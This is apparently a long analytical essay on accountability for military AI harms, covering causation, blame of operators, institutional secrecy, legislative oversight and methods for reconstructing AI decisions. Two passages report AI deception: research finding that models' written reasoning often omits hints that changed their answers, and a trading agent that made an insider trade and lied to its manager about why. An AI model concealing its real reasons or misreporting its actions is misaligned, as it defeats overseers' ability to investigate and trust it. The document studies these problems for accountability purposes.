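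Wei and Shu propose that the state should own the software around the model, including the part that routes tasks, keeps logs and requires human approval. Suppliers' models would be replaceable parts, and the logs would record which model and version the army used, what the model was asked, and where people intervened. In the summary example, the logs would show that the version changed on Tuesday, but only the vendor could investigate why the new version wrote longer sentences. Wei and Shu report no tests of their design.

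### Two errors that each suffice

Having many contributors also complicates the most familiar test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened *but for* a given error.

Suppose targeting software lists any building that either a facilities database or an image model identifies as military. One listed building is a former barracks that a farmers' cooperative bought three years ago. Nobody has updated the database, and the model mistakes the cooperative's lorries for army trucks. An officer relies on the list to approve a strike on the building.

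| Database entry | Model's classification | Is the building on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | Wrong | Yes |
| Corrected | Wrong | Yes |
| Out of date | Correct | Yes |
| Corrected | Correct | No |

The database manager can say that the model would have put the building on the list anyway, and the model's developer can say the same about the database. Both are right, so neither error passes the but-for test, even though the building would not have been on the list if both errors had been corrected.

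Thompson discusses a general form of this excuse: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. To avoid this, Thompson adopts a modified test from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If the model had classified the building correctly, the building would be on the list only because of the old database entry, so the entry is a cause. Likewise, if the database had been corrected, the model's error alone would have put the building on the list, so the error is a cause too.

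Suppose the software checks the database first and reads the model's classification only if it finds no military entry. Then the old entry alone put the building on the list. Thompson's wording of the test would still count the model's error as a cause, because the error would have been necessary if the entry had been correct. Porter and colleagues instead look for a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice. Their test can give a better answer if every condition in the set must actually have held. The model's error could matter only if the software read the classification, and it never did. So the investigator needs to know what the software read and in what order, which depends on the software around the neural network rather than the network itself.

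Another unfortunate effect of the but-for test is that it excuses the database manager and the developer but not the officer, who could have stopped the strike by refusing, whatever the software said. Anyone who relies on that test alone will overlook the two errors and hold only the officer responsible, as the last person who could have refused.

### Blame settles on the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the researcher Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that the public and the press often blame an accident on a human operator who had limited control over the system. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

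One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level that mattered, so a misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

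In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. When a pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the stall warning started again because the readings had returned to the range the computer accepted as valid. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. News reports led with the pilots' confusion. Elish adds that, under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so any failure after that is counted as the pilot's.

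Elish's paper also covers the Uber crash in Arizona, but it was published before the driver's case was decided. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own safety features were disabled while that software was driving. The safety driver was the only person convicted, which fits Elish's account well.

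Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the screen showed that the machine had not delivered the dose. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame straight after a highly publicised accident. An officer who approved a strike that made the news would be in that position.

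These few famous accidents show that people can blame operators unfairly, but not how often they do, and some of the operators did make serious mistakes. Recent experiments help a little with this question. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,800 people stories in which a two-member team at a bank made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories didn't show which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they had to imagine being the human themselves. Participants apparently thought that the AI had less freedom to act differently.

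Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. The jurors often moved the AI's share to the user or even the victim, and not only to the company that had deployed the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated.

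People with little control may not feel responsible, either. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone and choose how to deal with emergencies. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Participants whose software let them select only one action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six options, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible.

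None of these experiments involved officials, soldiers or real harm, so the exact numbers would probably not apply to a military inquiry. But together with Elish's cases, they make it likely that people who search without guidance for someone to blame will find the approving officer before the integrator.

### Can assigned roles solve it?

One objection is that many people have always contributed to decisions in ministries and armies, which deal with this by giving people defined jobs. Thompson is sympathetic to this objection. Investigators can trace responsibility further than they expect if they describe the outcome more narrowly. In an oil spill, for example, particular people failed to take the usual safety precautions, even if no individual caused all the environmental damage. Ignorance is also often a weak excuse, because to be responsible, managers, like commanders who use a model,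 need only have foreseen the type of mistake.

This works well for the cooperative's building. Somebody was supposed to keep the database current, somebody accepted the model's error rate, and somebody decided that one source was enough to list a building, though nobody decided to bomb a cooperative. Different people may be responsible for different parts of what happened. This is less satisfying than finding a single culprit, but responsibility can still be traced.

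Thompson admits that this approach has a limit, because the harm in a large disaster can be greater than the sum of the individual faults. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, therefore recommends appointing overseers to monitor how an organisation is set up and to change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If a structural fault later causes harm, it will be clear who should have dealt with it. Thompson notes the irony that this means "creating more hands", though with more precisely defined duties.

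For the army's summaries, the overseer could be an officer who must test the whole system after every update and can refuse to let it run. That officer would have had a fair chance of noticing that the last paragraphs were missing, and would be the right person to question if nobody had run the test.

This is difficult because the supply chain extends beyond the army. Thompson says that overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and that these needs conflict even within one organisation. Many of the people who know most about a commercial model work for the vendor, and the officer can test only the updates that the army hears about. A general can assign a duty to an officer by order, but can assign one to a data supplier's staff only through a contract, perhaps a subcontract that the army has never seen. An overseer without the necessary access or authority would be another crumple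 zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

AI makes the old problem of tracing responsibility worse, mainly because it spreads decisions across more organisations and lets some of them keep changing the product after delivery. But it doesn't make the problem insoluble. Cooper and colleagues describe tracing harms through reused models as "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier", which seems right as long as contracts require each supplier to keep records and hand them over.

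Tracing responsibility also requires an investigator who is willing to name people. The commission on the September 11 attacks interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson complains that the commission wrote "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it.

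## The view that institutions create the gap

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US military institute, Filler argues that institutions, not the technology, are to blame when accountability for military AI disappears. If nobody answers for a strike, Filler writes, that is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Filler compares this to the September 11 commission, whose members had the documents and the witnesses but chose not to name anyone responsible.

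Filler worries that AI can work as a "moral car wash". Confidence scores and validation checks distance a leader from a killing until the leader sees it as something the system authorised. Senior officers can also say they did not understand the software, which pushes the blame down to operators, as in Elish's crumple zones. Filler agrees that targeting software splits a decision into small technical steps, but holds leaders responsible for letting that become an excuse.

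Filler's answer follows naval practice. If a ship has a negligent collision while the captain is asleep, the navy still removes the captain for failing to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. Filler would hold a commander who delegates to software responsible in the same way.

A rule like this can always identify someone, so in one sense it closes every gap. But it settles only who has the duty to answer, not whether that person deserves blame. Losing a command is also a much lighter penalty than a conviction for manslaughter. The institutional view also implies that an army could nearly always have known and recorded the evidence an investigator later needs.

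### Somebody judged the system good enough

Kroll makes the best case for that claim. Before an agency uses a system, somebody decides it is fit for the purpose, and that person must have reasons, however informal. An investigator can ask for those reasons without examining how the model works. In the warehouse case, the investigator would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and why they thought a model tested on desert would work on farmland.

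The army can disclose any answers it has, and Kroll calls using the system without them "malpractice". Kroll compares this to medicine, where doctors can't foresee every outcome but still face punishment for falling below the accepted standard of care. Kroll writes that treating a system's effects as unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures".

Outsiders who cannot get the design documents can still measure what a system does. Journalists at ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a score that informs bail decisions in the US. They found that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll points out that this disparity follows mathematically from local arrest rates and a requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. The audit therefore led back to a design choice that somebody had made. The journalists could compare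 scores with later arrests, but outsiders would struggle to check a military system this way, because an army usually holds both the scores and the available information about who died.

Kroll sometimes overstates the case. Reasons can exist without anyone having written them down, and Kroll concedes that people who need design information generally cannot get it. Not every agency could have kept perfect records, even if it had wanted to. *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll's later paper, finds gaps between what traceability requires and the tools available to engineers.

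Still, there is decent evidence of neglect. As early as 2021, Horvitz and colleagues recommended that agencies log how people develop, operate and use AI systems, and be able to support forensic analysis in a criminal investigation. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compared the Pentagon's rules for buying software with what a hypothetical AI targeting system would need. The rules require continuous security testing, but set no AI-specific requirements for keeping datasets intact, protecting model files or vetting other companies' base models. The paper rates their coverage of AI traceability as only partial. Programme offices could choose to do more than the rules require.

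The US Army found a simpler failure in September 2025, when its chief technology officer reviewed an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. "We cannot see what users are doing," the resulting memo said, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). The contractor, Anduril, replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that developers had already dealt with the concerns. By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications and soldiers were using it in staged combat, while the Army was still trying to prove that it could secure the system (Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026)).

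The use of neural networks did not prevent anyone from logging what users did. If Anduril was right, developers fixed the problem within about a month of the memo, which suggests that logging had been missing because it was not a priority. However, the public evidence for the fix is the company's own statement.

Cases like this make it sensible to look for a human failure first. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, a 2026 paper, calls human failure "the null hypothesis" and warns against treating documented failures of engineering and oversight as a property of the machine. This position is more open to exceptions than Filler's claim about *any* gap, because a null hypothesis can turn out to be false.

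### A black box inside a black box

Keeping records helps only if an investigator can see them. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks writes that when a secretive institution adopts an opaque model, officials cannot see how the model reached its recommendation, and outsiders cannot see what the officials did with it. Deeks adds that even without bad intent, secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink because fewer people can object.

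The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes "double unaccountability". After a US drone strike kills civilians, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If a model helped choose the target, they also need to find out who trained it and who approved it.

For the narrow task of finding the people involved, an agency's secrecy seems to be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of explaining its model. An explainable model would be little use to someone who didn't know which agency had used it. If the agency opened its files, an investigator could learn a good deal about even an unexplained model, including its test results and who accepted them.

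*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) explains why a military might let this continue. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, starts from the idea that regulation, cost and caution will slow the spread of AI through civilian life. Outsiders also tend to catch the errors of civilian AI, as when a judge notices a legal citation that a chatbot invented or applicants sue over a discriminatory hiring tool.

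Military AI has much less of this correction. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies, and if some of the products fail, taxpayers bear the loss. Civilians harmed by targeting errors can rarely sue, because government liability is limited and the state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a court on national security grounds. Often nobody establishes what was actually at the target. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

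The Pentagon's AI strategy adds to the pressure. It states that "speed wins" and calls for a funding review of exercises that do not use enough AI. Some of the strategy's annexes are classified.

This argument is about incentives, and Sullivan does not show that military systems go uncorrected more often than civilian ones. Armies have strong reasons to fix a model that overlooks enemy tanks or wastes missiles on empty sheds, but they have weaker reasons to fix one whose mistakes harm only foreign civilians, and those mistakes matter most in the warehouse case.

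### Which secret stops which investigator

If an army inquiry, a court, a parliamentary committee and a newspaper all investigated the warehouse strike, secrecy would hinder each of them, but for different reasons.

The army's own inquiry has security clearance, so its main difficulty is likely to be getting information from the contractor. Deeks says government lawyers will struggle to trace a contractor's training data, and so to tell whether anyone obtained it unlawfully. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, quotes her warning that companies could "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government". If the army bought only a finished model, it may have no right to see the labelling guide. It could have asked for that right before signing the contract, but afterwards the supplier can call the guide a trade secret.

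A court can order a company to disclose a trade secret under seal. Getting secret information from the government is harder, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. According to Deeks, such cases also reach the courts so seldom that judges rarely get the chance to say who was responsible.

A legislature may not know there is anything to investigate. Patel explains that members of Congress won't necessarily learn that officials used AI to write an intelligence report, or what part an autonomous system played in civilian deaths. Officials can also mislead them without meaning to. In a case that did not involve AI, the office of the US intelligence director misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises their use.

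The newspaper can file a freedom of information request, but the US law does not apply to contractors, and the public generally doesn't know what is in their contracts. The army has to respond to a request for the labelling guide if it has a copy, even if only to say that it is classified, but the newspaper can't use the law to request a guide that only the contractor has. An agency that outsources work can therefore make records unavailable to the public without anyone deciding to hide them.

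Some of this secrecy has a good reason. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that details of how a system works could help an enemy poison its data or interfere with it. Horvitz and colleagues similarly warn that an adversary who gained access to the audit tools might learn how to attack the algorithm. Marijan expects militaries to accept "internal transparency", where their own operators understand the system, much more readily than evaluation by outsiders.

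But fear of helping the enemy doesn't explain why an army would fail to create a record, or would sign a contract that keeps its own investigators out. Patel also thinks governments can publish more than they usually admit. The US has released redacted opinions of its secret surveillance court, which showed the public how certain programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Yet when a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, it made no provision for publishing the lists.

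### Committees that can see secrets but not operations

Many democracies try to get around this problem by letting a few legislators see secret material. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these legislators could lawfully hear about a particular operation. It considers a proposed rule that a government must notify legislators within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon.

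The researchers scored six bodies on five features: a legal right to secret material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, power to publish findings, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six had some form of legal access and could meet in private. But after checking the statutory rules for particular operations, the researchers concluded that at most one of the six could receive the notification.

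| Body | Main obstacle to reviewing a particular operation |
|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | To act on its own initiative, it must agree with the prime minister that the operation is not ongoing |
| US congressional intelligence committees | They hear about covert action, but reports on military cyber operations go to the defence committees |
| German parliamentary control panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
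| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Australian intelligence and security committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| Indian defence committee | It has no legal right to secret operational briefings |

Malik and colleagues attribute the pattern to a political bargain in which governments let legislators see secrets in return for a promise not to second-guess ongoing operations.

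Because the researchers did the scoring themselves, they also had three separate instances of a language model score the same bodies from the same laws. The instances agreed closely (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53% of cases, mostly because the researchers had been more generous. All three instances gave a clear yes only to the US committees. This check is weak because copies of one model may misread a statute in the same way. No second person did the scoring either, so the wording of the laws is better evidence than the scores.

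The prospects for tracing responsibility after a harm are a little better than "at most one" suggests, because an investigator does not need an answer within 72 hours and the British obstacle can disappear once an operation ends. Canada, which Malik and colleagues discuss as a model for reform, lets a minister block a review only while the operation is running, and the minister must give reasons. In Australia, however, waiting wouldn't help, because the exclusion covers operations that "have been" undertaken.

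American law shows most clearly that these limits are choices. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain operations to kill or capture particular people, and a separate law sets the same deadline for sensitive military cyber operations. The Pentagon need only include its other offensive cyber operations in a quarterly briefing. Congress set these rules and could amend the law to require 48-hour notice for every use of an autonomous cyber weapon.

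Patel raises a difficulty that an amendment would not remove. Such reporting rules assume a distinct event to report, but software that supports battlefield command may run all day and contribute a little to hundreds of decisions. Legislators would have to decide which of those contributions count as events, and in this respect the technology itself does make oversight harder.

### If every record were open

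The institutional view is hard to test on real strikes because the files that would confirm or refute it are mostly closed, but the warehouse case can serve as a substitute. Suppose the army kept and released every record, including the labelling guide, the test report, the threshold log, the contracts and what the commander's screen showed.

Most of the tracing would then be easy. The investigator could name the contractor's supervisor, the engineer, the integrator, the officer who lowered the threshold, and the commander, and say what each did and when. To that extent the view looks right, and the unexplained score of 0.74 hardly matters.

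The investigator would still have to judge whether those people acted reasonably, as in any inquiry, and opacity makes this harder when nobody can tell whether the error was predictable. A test report covers only the tests that people thought to run. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* discusses a manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant, April, on the recommendation of a hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited, and Herbert has good reason to trust it and no way to see its reasoning. Blaming Herbert for the bias would be harsh. A defender of the institutional view would turn to whoever accredited the system, which is often right. But if the accreditors used the best tests available and still missed the bias, their excuse is at least as good as Herbert's, and probably better.

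Rerunning the model may not help much. Kroll argues that computers are deterministic, so an organisation that can't reproduce a decision has chosen to build its system badly. This is fair for a fixed model, but reproducing the score of 0.74 doesn't explain it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes a harder case, systems that keep adapting without a fixed goal. A small early difference can change how such a system develops, so an investigator would have to recreate everything it encountered. Very thorough logging might make a replay possible, but it would still be difficult to tell which of thousands of small changes led to the harm, or whether anyone should have foreseen it.

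Filler answers that if nobody can reliably understand a system in the setting where an army wants to use it, the army must not use it, and whoever authorises its use is culpable. This is a good rule for extreme cases. Accepting it also means partly accepting the view that opacity matters, because whether a choice counts as negligent then depends on how predictable the model is.

Filler also claims that a commander may do wrong by refusing an AI tool that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians, which makes the rule harder to apply. To decide whether to use the tool, the commander has to compare the model's likely errors with those of the people it would replace. Suppose that human analysts mistake four in every hundred civilian buildings for military ones, and that the model mistook two in every hundred in desert tests, but its error rate on farmland is unknown. If the army had farmland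 images and time to test, its failure to do so was negligent, and open records would show who was at fault. If it had neither, the records would show that the commander guessed, and reasonable people could still disagree about whether the guess was reckless.

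## How far an AI decision can be reconstructed afterwards

An investigator with all the records of the warehouse strike might still want to rerun the system to see whether it would mark the depot again, and why. This is fairly easy for a fixed image model if somebody kept the model file and the image. It is harder for an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use other software.

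Suppose the army had used an AI agent that looked up the building in the map database, counted the phones nearby, read recent patrol reports and wrote the commander a recommendation to strike. Many of the investigator's difficulties would come from missing records, though some would come from the agent's opacity and remain even if the records were complete.

### What a replay needs

An execution trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool uses of a system during one task. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, sets out what a trace must contain before anyone can replay an agent's decision. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, add the agent's memory. For the army's agent, the investigator would need:

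- the exact version of the model, because a cloud provider may silently put a new version behind the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out
- the whole prompt, including standing instructions that the commander never saw
- the map entry, patrol reports and other data that the agent retrieved, as they stood at the time
- the settings, such as how much randomness the software allows and how many steps the agent may take
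- every request the agent sent to another program, with the result
- anything the agent had stored from earlier tasks
- the code that turned the agent's text into a decision

These records can easily be wrong. Khatchadourian's own logs recorded a randomness setting of zero for some runs in which the software had never sent that setting to the provider. When the software couldn't find a decision in an agent's text, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. An investigator who trusted the logs might attribute to the agent a recommendation it never made.

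Some software can replay an AI agent's run exactly. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which, whenever the replayed agent repeats a request to the model, the software supplies the recorded answer instead of calling the model. This is a good way to check what happened, but it can't show whether the model would give the same answer again.

To find that out, the investigator has to rerun the model with the old map and the old patrol reports. Today's map may show the depot correctly, and a rerun with it would then test a different question. The agent may also request something it didn't request the first time, such as drone footage. The trace contains no response to that request, so the investigator has to decide what the agent should receive.

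### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An investigator can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time.

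Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open model produced 80 different answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" when it was run 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can affect the result:

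$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

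Thinking Machines Lab also wrote software that keeps the order of additions fixed. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

Even a server that handles one request at a time can answer the same request differently. To save work, servers keep intermediate results and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs of 80 multi-step tasks with and without this reuse, keeping the model and settings the same. With one small model, 37.4% of the tasks diverged at some point. This rose to 82.5% for a compressed version of the model, the kind people usually run on their own machines. Agents are especially vulnerable because one changed token in a request to another program can change the program's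 reply, and then the rest of the task.

Every run repeated exactly when the researchers switched off the reuse, or when they left it on but first restored the server's stored results. This partly supports Kroll's claim that computers are deterministic and that organisations choose to build systems they can't reproduce. But the result depended on the state of the server, which is not part of the request and which agencies are unlikely to record. An army could control that state on its own servers, but if it rented a model through a vendor's cloud, it would have to get the vendor to do so.

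*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has almost no effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but can have a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Clear-cut decisions should therefore be easier to reproduce than close calls, but a recommendation that turned out to be wrong may well have been a close call.

### Many reruns instead of one

Khatchadourian measured how often AI agents repeat both a decision and the steps they take to reach it. The agents reviewed 50 invented alerts about financial transactions and had to escalate, dismiss or investigate each one. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, made the same decision in all three runs on 72% of the alerts, but used the same tools in the same order on only 44%. A small Qwen model repeated both its decision and its sequence of tools in all eight runs on every alert. Claude ran with the provider's default randomness,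 so some of its variation probably came from ordinary sampling. Repetition also doesn't show that a decision is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

Three matching reruns don't prove much either. If a model gives one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often the replayed action matches the original, without assuming that it will.

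This rate may be more useful than an exact replay for tracing responsibility, because it helps show whether people could have foreseen the error. If the agent mistakenly recommends striking the depot in 30 of 100 reruns, a tester who had tried the same case five times would have had an 83% chance of seeing the mistake, so it would be hard to claim that nobody could have known. If the agent makes the mistake once in 10,000 reruns, the tester has a good excuse for missing it, though whoever accepted that rate may still have to explain why.

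### Which inputs mattered

None of this explains why the system marked the building. One approach, a feature-importance explanation, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. SHAP, a common method, calculates how much the output changes when an input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose the original image model scores the warehouse at 0.30 when an analyst edits both the covered trucks and the guards out of the photograph. The score is 0.60 with only the trucks, 0.40 with only the guards, and 0.74 with both. The trucks raise the score by 0.30 if they are added first and by 0.34 if they are added after the guards, so their SHAP value is the average, 0.32. The guards raise it by 0.10 or 0.14, so their value is 0.12. The two values add up to 0.44, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.74.

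This would be a useful lead, because it points back to the contractor's labelling guide. But the numbers depend on what the analyst puts in place of the trucks. Bare ground might give one result and parked cars another, and an edited image may look unlike anything in the model's training data. The number of combinations also grows quickly, passing a million at 20 inputs, so for a long prompt the software has to estimate the shares from a sample.

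SHAP's shares of credit also don't measure blame. In the case of the farmers' cooperative, SHAP would split the credit equally between the old database entry and the model's mistake. That is better than the but-for test, which counts neither as a cause, but it doesn't show whether the database manager was more careless than the developer.

Ren and colleagues discuss a study of financial classification in which language models were asked which inputs mattered, and their answers did not match what had driven their decisions.

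### The model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text shows how a model reached its decision, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the hint appears in the written reasoning.

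Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025, and Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, mentioned it in 39% of such cases.

Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning left out the hint in 30.3% of them. The best model left it out in 10% of cases and the worst in 60%.

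The result depends heavily on the method. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 2025 figure, possibly because the hints were more explicit, the provider had updated the model, or the grading was more generous. Grading the 12 models a different way gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. The tests also used exam questions and models weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may be different for a current military system.

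How often the reasoning mentioned the hint also varied widely with the type of hint. It mentioned an illicitly obtained answer key 79% of the time, the professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before 36% of the time.

A military file could easily contain something like the professor's opinion. Suppose a colonel had added a note to a patrol report saying that the building was obviously an arms dump. The agent might follow the colonel but write a recommendation that mentioned only trucks and guards. The stated reasoning would then leave out a person whom the investigator would want to question. If the army had kept the whole prompt, it would be better evidence than the explanation, because the investigator could find the note, delete it, and rerun the agent several times to see whether the recommendation changed.

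An army or agency that saves only a model's final recommendation may be discarding the more informative part of its output. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the 12 models' working in about 87% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

Stated reasons can also be false. In an experiment Ren and colleagues describe, a trading agent made an insider trade and gave its manager a false reason for it. They advise reviewers to treat an agent's explanation as a claim to test, which seems right. An investigator would treat the commander's explanation the same way.

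### Inside the model and its training data

An investigator with access to the weights can ignore the model's own account and examine the calculation. As a network processes an input, its units produce numbers, which engineers call activations. Engineers can train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns a set of activations $x$ into a score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

They adjust $w$ and $b$ until the score is high when a given fact is true and low when it is false. For the warehouse model, they might use a few hundred images of food depots and munitions stores. If the probe then distinguished the two in new images, the network must have contained the information needed to do so, even though its output was wrong. That would suggest that better training could have prevented the mistake.

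A probe can find information that the model never used. To check whether the model used it, engineers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. If it does, they have found a cause inside the model, but showing that anyone was negligent would still require knowing what a competent tester would have noticed.

Such evidence would be easy to attack if it changed with the load on the server. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) is fairly reassuring, at least for the stage when a model is reading its prompt, because it supports an earlier finding that batch size barely affects the activations at that stage.

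Tracing an output to the training data is harder. The most direct way to test whether the contractor's labels produced the score of 0.74 is to retrain the model without those images. Doing this repeatedly with a large language model is far too expensive, so researchers rely on approximations.

Retraining even a small model may not settle the question. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites experiments in which numerical variation during training made about as much difference as changing the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Suppose two training runs on the same images give the depot 0.74 and 0.69. If a third run without the contractor's images gives 0.70, it proves very little. Engineers would have to get the images from the contractor, train several models with them and several without, and compare the averages.

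These methods give some support to the view that opacity is the obstacle. An investigator can often learn which inputs mattered and sometimes what information the model contained, but with less confidence than someone who has found a faulty line in a conventional program.

### Finding the faulty step

Engineers who repair AI agents do a narrower version of the investigator's job, called failure attribution. They identify which component caused a task to fail and at which step in the execution trace. The component is usually one of several agents working together, such as one that plans the task or one that searches the web.

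Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first benchmark for doing this automatically, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. For each failure, the aim is to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ turns failure into success}\,\}$$

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked language models to find the same mistakes. With GPT-4o, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

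Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers can't reliably find the fault from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. If an agent reports the wrong opening hours for a museum, for example, the log doesn't show whether it misread a web page or received the wrong page from another agent.

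Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, came out in April 2026 and includes the missing inputs. The researchers ran three agent systems on web research and programming tasks and collected 220 traces of failed runs. A program between each system and its language model recorded every request and response. The traces also include the prompts, tools and each system's design.

Three experts again labelled the failures. Chen and colleagues measured how far they agreed in the first round with Krippendorff's alpha:

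$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, so even people who build such systems fairly often disagreed about where a system had gone wrong. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and the benchmark uses their consensus as the right answer.

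With full traces, an AI investigator based on GPT-4o identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. With only the outputs, it did so about 54% and 17% of the time. In relative terms, full traces improved accuracy by 22% for the component and 76% for the step.

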